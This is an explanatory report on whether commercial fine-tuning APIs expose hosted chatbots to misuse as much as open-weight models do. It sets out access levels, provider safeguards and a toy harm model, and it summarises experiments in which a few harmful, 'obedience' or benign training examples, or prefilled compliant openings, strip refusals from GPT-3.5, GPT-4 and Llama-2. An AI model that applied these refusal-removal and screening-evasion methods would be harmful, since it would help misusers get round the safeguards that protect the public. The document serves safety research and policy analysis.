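# Does fine-tuning access make commercial chatbot APIs as exposed to misuse as open-weight models?

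## Three kinds of access to a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and let the public use it over the internet (a closed model). Others publish the model so that anyone can download it (an open model). Several companies with closed models have also sold a service called fine-tuning, in which the company trains a private copy of its model on data the customer supplies. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, has argued in a policy brief that this service moves the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one. How much closer depends on what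 the customer can change and what the company still controls.

### Weights and refusals

A developer keeps or publishes a language model mostly as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small chatbot by today's standards, has about seven billion of them. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, while everyone else has to request access from someone who has them.

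Training sets the weights in stages. During pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the true continuation more likely. After this stage, the model has learned a lot about chemistry, computer security and many other subjects, but it does not reliably refuse to share it. Developers add that behavior afterwards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most common techniques. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between answers supply the training signal. Refusal training is the part of this work that makes a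 model decline harmful requests.

Much of a model's underlying knowledge survives refusal training. Auditors rely on this when they fine-tune a model to search for dormant harmful abilities, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the knowledge, so fine-tuning, which changes the weights, can change the refusals too.

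Providers often put further safeguards around a model, such as filters that check the prompt or the answer. These filters are separate programs that run where the provider runs the model, so a person who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Its weights stay private, and customers' software sends it requests and receives replies through an API (application programming interface). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Such a model is not necessarily open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count Meta's Llama models as open source, because they come with restrictive licence terms and without the training code. Nobody can recall published weights once other people have copied them.

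The same work sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone can use. Three matter most for misuse of chatbots: query access (sending prompts to a hosted model and reading its answers), fine-tuning access, and possession of the weights. A developer can grant different levels to different people. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) gives the example of a company that gives its weights to a government safety institute, offers fine-tuning to trusted researchers and provides everyone else with a chat interface.

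Hosting a model lets its developer control access to it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a defence of hosted deployment, compares this arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The paper separates use controls, which govern what people do with a model, from modification controls, which stop people from altering the model to escape the use controls. The developer of a hosted model can also permit authorised modifications "at arm's length", and fine-tuning through an API is one such modification. It stays within Shevlane's scheme only if the provider can tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. The provider has to judge this from a file of training examples and the behaviour of the fine-tuned model.

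### How supervised fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer trains the model on examples of good answers. The procedure is much the same at the large providers. In OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer first prepares a file of example conversations. Each typically contains a system message (standing instructions to the model), a user's message and the answer the customer wants the model to give. In OpenAI's sample file, a user asks about the weather in ten American cities, and each answer is a correctly formatted request to a weather service. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with fifty. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends 100 to 500.

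The customer then uploads the file, picks a base model, which can be one they have already fine-tuned, and starts a training job. Before training, the provider may check the uploaded data automatically, a step called dataset screening. At Microsoft, harmful content above a set severity makes the job fail. If the data pass, the provider's computers train the model, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI then tests the resulting model in 13 categories of harmful output and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail. A model that passes becomes available at a private endpoint, an address to which the customer's software can send prompts. The customer uses it as before, changing only the model name in the request.

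The training itself comes down to one formula. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the original model and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them. The file holds $m$ examples, and the $i$-th consists of a system message $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning looks for

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

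The aim is to find the change to the weights that makes the example answers as probable as possible, given the messages that come before them. The logarithm turns each probability into a penalty. An answer that the model would give with certainty adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the answers the model is currently least likely to give add the most. The software cannot find the best change in a single step, so it works through the examples in small batches. For each batch, it calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the penalty, then takes a small step in that direction. One pass through the whole file is an epoch, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps.

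The formula covers only what is in the file, so it does not reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Refusals persist only to the extent that the new weights happen to preserve them. This is a concern even for honest customers, so researchers study both deliberate attacks and benign fine-tuning, which is training on ordinary data with no intent to weaken safeguards.

The formula is also the same whoever runs it. Qi and colleagues give one formula for both Llama-2, whose weights they could train themselves, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI trained for them behind its API. Differences between the two routes must come from other factors, such as the data a provider accepts, the settings it offers and what it does with the finished model.

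Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. With low-rank adapters, the trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them, built from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full training. Reinforcement fine-tuning does not require example answers. In the version that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes, the customer supplies a grader, the system samples several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

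Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy of the model, so a public chatbot such as ChatGPT keeps its original weights. Someone who fine-tunes the refusals out of a hosted model gets an unrestricted private assistant. They can harm other people with it only through what they do with it, whether by using its answers or by building a product on it that other people use.

### What the customer controls and what the provider keeps

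Customers control fine-tuning mainly through the data they supply. They have few other settings. For supervised jobs, OpenAI's *Jobs*, the reference page for its fine-tuning interface, lists the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. When Qi and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, they could set only the number of epochs. Google adds a choice of adapter size. While a job runs, customers of both companies can follow the loss (the penalty in the formula above) and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, both on the training data and on any examples they held back.

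Customers also get checkpoints, which are versions of the model from earlier in training. OpenAI saves those from the last three epochs, and customers can send prompts to them but never receive the files. Some services that train open-weight models for a fee do let customers download their checkpoints. Nebius, a cloud computing company, explains how in *How to fine-tune your custom model*. Customers who download them hold the weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. A model offered through a fine-tuning API is therefore not necessarily hosted in the sense used above.

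The provider of a private model keeps the training code, the original weights and the customer's fine-tuned weights. It also sees the traffic. OpenAI stores answers from one of its main interfaces for 30 days by default. Its *Safety checks* page describes a system that classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. OpenAI can delay an answer while it runs a further check, block a single user, or warn a customer organisation and later cut it off. The page also mentions safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but it does not commit OpenAI to using the whole system on fine-tuned copies of models older than GPT-5.

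A provider can also withdraw a model. OpenAI says that fine-tuned versions shut down together with their base model, and it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster shutdown. Customers cannot keep a fine-tuned copy running after that without the provider's help.

A holder of open weights does not depend on a provider in any of these ways. The holder chooses the data, the training method and every setting, can read or edit individual weights, and can pass the modified model on to others. No provider screens the data or logs the prompts. The licence may forbid some uses, but it has to be enforced through the law. Any other protection has to be in the weights themselves. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive further training by someone who holds its weights. The holder still has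 to find the computing power and work without anything the developer has not published, which often includes the original training data.

| | Query access | Fine-tuning access | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can do | Send prompts, read answers | The same, and have the provider train a private copy | Run, inspect, edit, retrain and share the model |
| Where the model runs | Provider's computers | Provider's computers | Any computer with enough power |
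| Who decides how training goes | Provider | Customer chooses the data and a few settings, provider the rest | Holder |
| View of the inside | Usually none | Loss, token accuracy, answers from checkpoints | Weights and all internal computations |
| Filters outside the model | At the provider's choice | At the provider's choice | At the holder's choice |
| Who can log its use | Provider | Provider, which also has the training data | Holder |
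| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Yes, including the customer's copy | No |

### Threat vectors and grey-box access

Security researchers have long classified access by how much of a system an outsider can see. A person with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while a person with white-box access sees everything. Grey-box access falls between the two, and Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) applied the term to chatbot APIs in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They observed that studies of attacks on language models typically assumed one of the two extremes, although real APIs had come to offer much more than text generation. They examined three such additions to GPT-4: fine-tuning, function calling (which lets the model set off actions in other software) and retrieval from documents that a customer uploads. Each opened what they call new "threat vectors", meaning routes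 by which someone can cause harm with or through a model.

Authors disagree about whether fine-tuning access is black-box, grey-box or white-box. Casper and colleagues reserve "grey-box" for a limited view of a model's inner workings, such as the activity of its neurons. They associate fine-tuning with white-box access, or with a similar arrangement in which users cannot take the weights away. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also includes fine-tuning in its definition of white-box access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term "black-box fine-tuning interface access", because the customer can only upload data and observe the output. The broad definition in Pelrine and colleagues is the most useful for discussing misuse.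 It classes any access between querying a model and possessing its weights as grey-box, including fine-tuning access.

The threat surface is the set of all threat vectors open to a given attacker. Its size is a poor guide to the expected harm, which also depends on how capable the model is, how many people try each route, how often they succeed, and what they could have done anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term marginal risk for the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The term can also be applied to the harm that a new fine-tuning service adds.

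Experiments on refusals usually use a narrower measure, such as the harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues defined this as the share of harmful test requests for which a model's answer gets the worst possible score from a judge, which in their case was another language model. A high rate means that the refusals are gone, but it doesn't measure whether the answers would have helped anyone do damage.

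## What can be argued from access alone

Comparing the two kinds of access answers part of the question without any experiments. It also shows why people who agree on the experiments can still disagree about whether hosted models are safer.

### Why people expect hosted models to be safer

The belief that hosted models are safer dates back to the first commercial services. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, for GPT-3 models, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run models of that size, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. OpenAI wrote that an API "feels inherently safer" because it could not predict what people would do with the models. In the same post, it offered to let customers train the models on their own examples, but did not discuss how that might affect safety.

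Shevlane gave the fuller argument two years later. A model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who shares the file cannot limit it to good uses, because recipients have either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. Because its answers were often offensive, they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot. Hosting avoids this problem by letting people use the tool without having the file.

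Four premises support the case for hosting, and fine-tuning affects them differently. One is that the provider can monitor use. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been published, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not monitor them. But monitoring only helps if the provider can recognise misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that attackers and defenders both search software for vulnerabilities, so a provider cannot tell the purpose from the request alone.

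The provider can also filter prompts and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable such filters. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model cannot disable them, so the provider can keep filtering even if fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals.

Providers can also fix faults in a model they serve through an API. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Fine-tuning limits this ability somewhat, because correcting the original model does not by itself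 correct the copies that customers have already trained. The provider has to retrain those copies or withdraw them.

Finally, a provider that offers fine-tuning can still cut off users or deal only with customers it has approved. In 2020, OpenAI reviewed every application built on its API before allowing it to go live.

These premises describe what a provider can do. To conclude that hosted models are in fact safer, one must also assume that providers use these powers, that the safeguards work, and that the weights stay private. On the last point, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no known, publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones.

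### The argument that fine-tuning closes the gap

The Stanford HAI brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi et al., 2024) makes the opposing case. It starts from the companies' own position that a language model is not high-risk if its provider adds reasonable safeguards. Much of that protection consists of refusals, which fine-tuning cheaply removed from both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, and Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight one. The brief therefore argues that a hosted model that customers can fine-tune is "much closer" in risk to an open one.

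The brief says in one place that fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open models, in another that the risks are similar, and in the policy discussion that they are "the same". Only the first and weakest claim follows from the evidence. Removing a hosted model's refusals removes one safeguard, but the provider still has its logs and filters and can close accounts.

The brief's list of five possible defences supports this reading. Two of them, filtering harmful material out of the original training data and building models that resist harmful fine-tuning, could also protect an open-weight model. The other three need a provider to carry them out: screening customers' training data, filtering the model's answers, and repeating the safety training after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Henderson and colleagues argue that none of the defences is foolproof and that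 hosted and open models are therefore on "a relatively even playing field" for now. But a safeguard that some attackers can beat may still stop others. Henderson and colleagues also grant that closed models may suit future defences better, with some loss of privacy for customers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies the argument to policy, arguing that restricting open-weight models would not fix the fine-tuning weakness of hosted models. This is true, but someone who accepts it could just as well conclude that governments should restrict fine-tuning services too, instead of leaving open-weight models alone.

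Part of the dispute arises because people run three comparisons together:

- (a) a hosted model with fine-tuning access, against the same hosted model without it
- (b) a hosted model with fine-tuning access, against the same model with its weights published
- (c) a hosted model with fine-tuning access, against the open-weight models that actually exist

A claim that is true of one can be false of another.

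### Adding fine-tuning to a hosted model

A customer who gains fine-tuning access can still send prompts to the original model. Every threat vector that was open before stays open, and new ones may appear. If $S_{\text{query}}$ is the threat surface with query access and $S_{\text{tune}}$ the surface with fine-tuning access, then

$$S_{\text{query}} \subseteq S_{\text{tune}}$$

Adding a function such as fine-tuning to an API can enlarge its attack surface or leave it unchanged, but cannot shrink it. The surface grew with each of the GPT-4 functions that Pelrine and colleagues attacked.

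The growth would be zero if prompts alone could already get everything out of the model that a fine-tuned copy gives. Prompts can get some of it, since people have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The changes made by fine-tuning last, so the attacker does not have to find a working jailbreak for each request. Fine-tuning may also teach the model things it did not know. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) expected removing safeguards to be extremely cheap, but were much less sure that an attacker could add a dangerous ability, since that depends on finding suitable training data. Their paper is mainly about open-weight models, but they thought many of its arguments also applied to hosted ones.

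The result assumes that the provider changes nothing else. But the provider might start checking identities when it introduces fine-tuning, or sell fine-tuning only to selected firms. The threat surface stays the same for people who cannot get fine-tuning. The provider also gains evidence, because a file full of harmful examples is a clearer sign of bad intent than one odd prompt. If the new checks catch people who would otherwise have misused the model through prompts, the expected harm could fall even though the threat surface grows.

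### The same model, hosted or published

If a developer publishes the weights of a model it has been offering for fine-tuning, anyone with enough computing power can train the model on the same file a customer would have uploaded, without the provider's checks and limits. Someone who has the weights can do nearly everything a fine-tuning customer can, and much more.

In an appendix, Chan and colleagues compare fine-tuning through an API with fine-tuning a downloadable model. The API is easier for beginners because the provider supplies the computers and the code. It was also cheap in 2023, when OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens of training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But customers have less control over the training, and the provider can oversee it and filter the data. They conclude that fine-tuning a downloadable model is generally more powerful, with more potential for both benefit and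 harm. They also write that the provider's safeguards ensure nobody fine-tunes a hosted model for malicious ends. That claim is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they concede that the filters may be easy to circumvent.

An unskilled attacker does not need to fine-tune an open-weight model, because they can download one that someone else has already modified. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, already has thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards. The convenience of an API is therefore not an exception to the rule that weight holders can do more, even though an attacker with little skill and no hardware might manage to upload a file but not to train a model.

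Sources disagree about the cost of removing safeguards. Henderson and colleagues found it "just as easy and affordable" to get around the safeguards of closed models as those of open ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, but the prices quoted in the two works do not support that claim. Fine-tuning the refusals out of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, while the MAIAM paper cites under $200 for undoing the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chatbot. The gap between these prices means little because they come from different experiments on different models. Open weights do make every attack after the first cheaper. Once someone has posted a modified model, the next person pays only to download and run it, whereas each new customer of a hosted service has to repeat the training or borrow an account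 that the provider can close.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, made the same comparison in a report on open-weight models. In the chapter on misuse, *Public Safety*, NTIA accepts that people can jailbreak closed models or fine-tune them through APIs. But it notes that a host can moderate the data users send and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning. Neither measure works reliably against someone who holds the weights, because they can skip both.

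NTIA and Henderson and colleagues reach different conclusions, but both accept that a host has defences that the publisher of a model lacks. NTIA did not measure how well those defences work. It wrote that there was limited technical understanding of how different safeguards compare, and that the protections available to closed models "might end up providing significant additional protection". The answer depends mainly on how many attackers the host's safeguards stop, which cannot be determined from access alone.

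A few threat vectors exist only where there is a service to attack. One is model stealing, in which users train their own model on a hosted model's answers. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries as a defence. This threat doesn't apply to models that are free to download. A service may also hold customers' documents or connect to their software, and an attacker may try to reach those through the model.

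The other reason is that a service has many users besides the attacker. In some of the attacks by Pelrine and colleagues, the person harmed was the end user of the fine-tuned model. Someone with open weights can also build a deceptive product, but people may trust a product more if it runs on the model of a well-known company they trust. Pelrine and colleagues also suggest that an outsider could plant bad examples in data that an honest developer collects from users. This is not an exception, because the same could happen to a developer who trains an open-weight model.

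These exceptions are weak reasons to favour publication. The weights are the largest secret a provider holds, and publishing them reveals that secret to everyone. Attackers can also use open weights to develop methods that work on hosted models. NTIA mentions a jailbreak for Meta's Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives attackers more to work with than selling fine-tuning access to the same model.

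### Hosted models and the open models that exist

An attacker can rarely choose between a fine-tuning API and open weights for the same model. A company that sells access to its best model has usually not released the weights, and the open-weight alternatives come from elsewhere or are weaker models from the same company. The reasoning about threat surfaces then no longer holds, because the two kinds of access are to different models. A fine-tuning customer has fewer ways to misuse a model than someone who has the weights, but the customer's model may be more capable. The gap in capability is a matter of months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

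Recent official and expert assessments do not settle whether fine-tuning access makes hosted models as exposed to misuse as open-weight ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts API fine-tuning among the forms of access often called "closed", and it says safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones. Its chapter on open-weight models does not separately judge hosted models that customers can fine-tune. The Singapore document, a research agenda, distinguishes models that might enable acute misuse if someone published their weights from models that might pose major risks however their developers deploy them, but it does not say where a fine-tunable hosted model would fall.

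### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how a larger threat surface can go with less harm. It multiplies several factors together, as risk analysts often do. Chan and colleagues, for instance, define risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure to it, and vulnerability to its effects. Here, let the harm in a year be

$$H = N \times p \times T \times u$$

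where $N$ is the number of would-be misusers, $p$ is the share who succeed in getting an unrestricted model, $T$ is the number of weeks they can use it before someone cuts them off, and $u$ is its usefulness, meaning the harm that one successful misuser does with it per week. All the numbers below are invented. For simplicity, a year has fifty weeks and every model starts with a usefulness of 1.

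| | Would-be misusers | Success rate | Weeks before cut-off | Usefulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, prompts only | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Hosted model with fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Open-weight model | 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 45,000 |

If the two models are equally useful, fine-tuning makes the hosted model five times as harmful as it was with prompts alone, and the open-weight model is nine times as harmful as the fine-tuned hosted model. The Stanford brief's warning and NTIA's reply could both be right in this scenario.

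Now make the hosted model more useful and leave everything else alone:

| Usefulness of the fine-tunable hosted model | Its harm | Harm from the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 9 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 12 | 60,000 | 45,000 |

The ranking reverses when the hosted model is more than nine times as useful. In general, the fine-tunable hosted model does more harm when

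$$\frac{u_{\text{hosted}}}{u_{\text{open}}} > \frac{N_{\text{open}} \; p_{\text{open}} \; T_{\text{open}}}{N_{\text{hosted}} \; p_{\text{hosted}} \; T_{\text{hosted}}}$$

The tipping point therefore depends heavily on how quickly the provider cuts off misusers. If it does so after one week instead of ten, the hosted model has to be 90 times as useful as the open-weight model before it does more harm. If the provider never notices them, the hosted model only has to be 1.8 times as useful.

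Usefulness for a particular crime need not rise smoothly with general ability, so two models released a few months apart could differ ninefold. If a task is just beyond the open-weight model's ability and just within the hosted model's, the open-weight model is almost useless for it, and the ratio of the hosted model's usefulness to the open-weight model's has no upper limit. But both models may be good enough at writing spam that the better one adds almost nothing. The ranking can therefore differ from one kind of misuse to the next.

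The calculation also leaves out that people can switch models. Suppose the hosted model has a usefulness of 5 and, considered alone, causes 25,000 units of harm, well below the open model's 45,000. If the 500 people who succeed with it would otherwise have used the open model, each does 4 extra units of harm a week for ten weeks, so opening the fine-tuning service adds 20,000 units to the total. With a usefulness of 1, it would add nothing. A policymaker deciding whether to allow a new service should therefore care mostly about the harm it adds, which can be large even when the service causes less harm than the open model.

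### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

This added harm is called marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues centred their analysis of open models on it. They say a study of misuse should describe the threat and the existing risk and defences, give evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily society could defend itself, and state its assumptions. They judged six of the seven misuse studies they examined to be incomplete.

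In the first of their two case studies, they judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software vulnerabilities automatically to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. In the second, they judged the marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict particular individuals, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone.

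Kapoor and colleagues apply the method mainly to open models, but they allow for other baselines, including a hosted release of the same model. They warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, giving the example that API safeguards are weak against fine-tuning. Their method works just as well for a fine-tuning service, with existing open-weight models as part of the baseline.

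The answer depends on the date. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than open sources on the internet did. If so, neither kind of model added almost anything for that purpose, and it hardly mattered which one an attacker had. By 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies were releasing models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

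If every developer measures against the latest models, the total risk can also rise without any single release looking dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines that developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Petropoulos and colleagues similarly criticize the standard OpenAI used when it decided to publish gpt-oss, calling it "a moving target". OpenAI first fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, then concluded that it was no more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed.

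Fine-tuning makes the problem worse because a provider can defend a fine-tuning service by pointing to the open-weight models that attackers already have, while a developer can defend publishing its weights by pointing to the hosted models that attackers can already fine-tune. A fixed baseline avoids this circularity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes one by first estimating each step of a scenario for a world in which nobody uses language models. But this method estimates the risk from language models as a whole, so someone still has to work out how much of it comes from a particular fine-tuning service or set of published weights.

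## Experiments on hosted models: refusals before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can directly test comparison (a), a hosted model with fine-tuning against the same model without it, by sending the model harmful requests, having the provider fine-tune it, and sending the requests again. Three teams did this with OpenAI's models in the second half of 2023, soon after the company began to sell fine-tuning for its chatbots. Each team's fine-tuned model complied with most of the harmful requests it received. It is harder to tell how much of this compliance an attacker could have got with prompts alone.

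### Ten harmful examples

Qi and colleagues collected 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies forbid, 30 in each of 11 categories ranging from malware and fraud to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. GPT-4 read each answer alongside the policy and scored the answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does exactly what the user asked). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

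The original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 1.8%. The team then paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune it on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and the rate rose to 88.8%. The training examples did not overlap with the test requests, so the model had done more than memorise ten answers. The team also trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same ten examples, without going through a provider, and its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five updates to the weights.

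The team also fine-tuned the model on ten conversations that taught it to put obedience first but contained nothing openly harmful. To simulate an honest customer, the team used Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets that developers use to improve how models follow instructions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
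| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 examples) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (about 14,600 examples) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The "before" figures for the same model differ because the team used a different system message with each kind of data, both in training and in testing.

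GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than Llama in every row, but this is weak evidence that hosted models are easier to corrupt. The team chose the learning rate and batch size for Llama but could set only the number of epochs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama's rate rose to 80.3% when it was trained on 50 harmful examples instead of ten. The team also tested the models trained on 100 harmful examples on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal instead of asking GPT-4 to score them. Llama did worse on this test, complying with 95.6% of the requests, compared with 85.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

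These results describe OpenAI's service as it was in 2023. As far as the researchers knew, their training data triggered none of OpenAI's checks, and they reported the problem to the company before publishing. A model that complies with nine in ten harmful requests would presumably fail the test that OpenAI now runs on fine-tuned models before deployment, so the simplest version of the attack may no longer work. But the paper's trials of countermeasures suggest that a careful attacker could hide the change.

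### GPT-4 and harmful data

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a red-teaming project with OpenAI, in which the researchers attacked GPT-4, the most capable model of its day, to find its weaknesses. They had GPT-4 fine-tuned on 340 harmful examples and then tried 59 other requests. One author generated the answers and another labelled them in a single-blind procedure. GPT-4 complied fully or partly with 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after. The four requests that the original model accepted were mild, such as one for tax advice and one for an article promoting gambling.

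The second figure comes from so few requests that sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 86% and 98%. The test requests also came from the same pool as the training requests, which makes the test easier for the attacker. The team therefore wrote 16 harder requests. The fine-tuned model answered ten at once and the other six after further conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing those six.

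A weaker model had written the training answers, so they probably taught GPT-4 little it didn't already know. Fine-tuning also barely reduced its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. Both facts suggest the training removed the refusals and left the knowledge in place. Zhan and colleagues estimated that an outsider could repeat the whole attack for under $245, most of it for preparing the data.

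After the team reported its findings, OpenAI began filtering out some harmful training data, but the team's own 340 examples still got through. Pelrine and colleagues, who published later, found that OpenAI was blocking the same dataset. Both reports could be correct if OpenAI tightened its filter in the meantime.

### GPT-4 and harmless data

Pelrine and colleagues first tried to train GPT-4 on openly harmful examples, but OpenAI rejected the data. It accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. The team then used data that a filter has no obvious reason to reject: 100 questions with safe answers, 1,000 examples from Alpaca, and 10,000 passages from books, which the model had to continue.

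The test used the 520 requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4 again scored the answers. In the main version of the test, each request came with the opening words of a compliant answer, which can lead a model to continue it. An appendix reports the results for requests without those opening words.

| Training data | GPT-4, plain request | GPT-4, with an opening | GPT-3.5, plain request | GPT-3.5, with an opening |
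|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 63.7% |
| 10 harmful examples | Rejected | Rejected | 59.4% | 89.6% |
| 100 harmful examples | Rejected | Rejected | 76.7% | 91.9% |
| 100 questions with safe answers | 37.3% | 71.2% | 51.5% | 78.5% |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples | 0.0% | 1.3% | 21.5% | 87.1% |
| 10,000 book passages | 23.3% | 34.4% | 26.2% | 54.8% |

Training on the 100 safe answers raised GPT-4's harmfulness rate from 0.8% to 71.2%, while training on 1,000 Alpaca examples barely changed it. Training on the book passages even lowered GPT-3.5's rate when the request came with an opening. The paper gives a likely reason in its discussion of GPT-4, which often repeated the question or went off topic instead of answering after this training. A harmfulness rate can therefore fall because a model has become less useful rather than more careful.

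Another version of GPT-4, which the team trained on two harmless datasets, complied with only 3.5% of the plain requests but 80.8% of those that came with an opening. OpenAI's current test of finished models might miss such a model, depending on how the company words its test requests. The GPT-4 of 2023 is long out of date, and these figures cannot be applied to its successors.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

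The results for harmless data suggest that fine-tuning can remove refusals even without harmful examples, so even a good filter for harmful examples may not solve the problem.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites part of what earlier training put into the weights. The other is that a developer has to balance helpfulness against caution, and a dataset of requests and helpful answers pushes the model towards helpfulness. Pelrine and colleagues cite a third view, in which fine-tuning puts a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has, and harmless training replaces a cautious wrapper with a neutral one.

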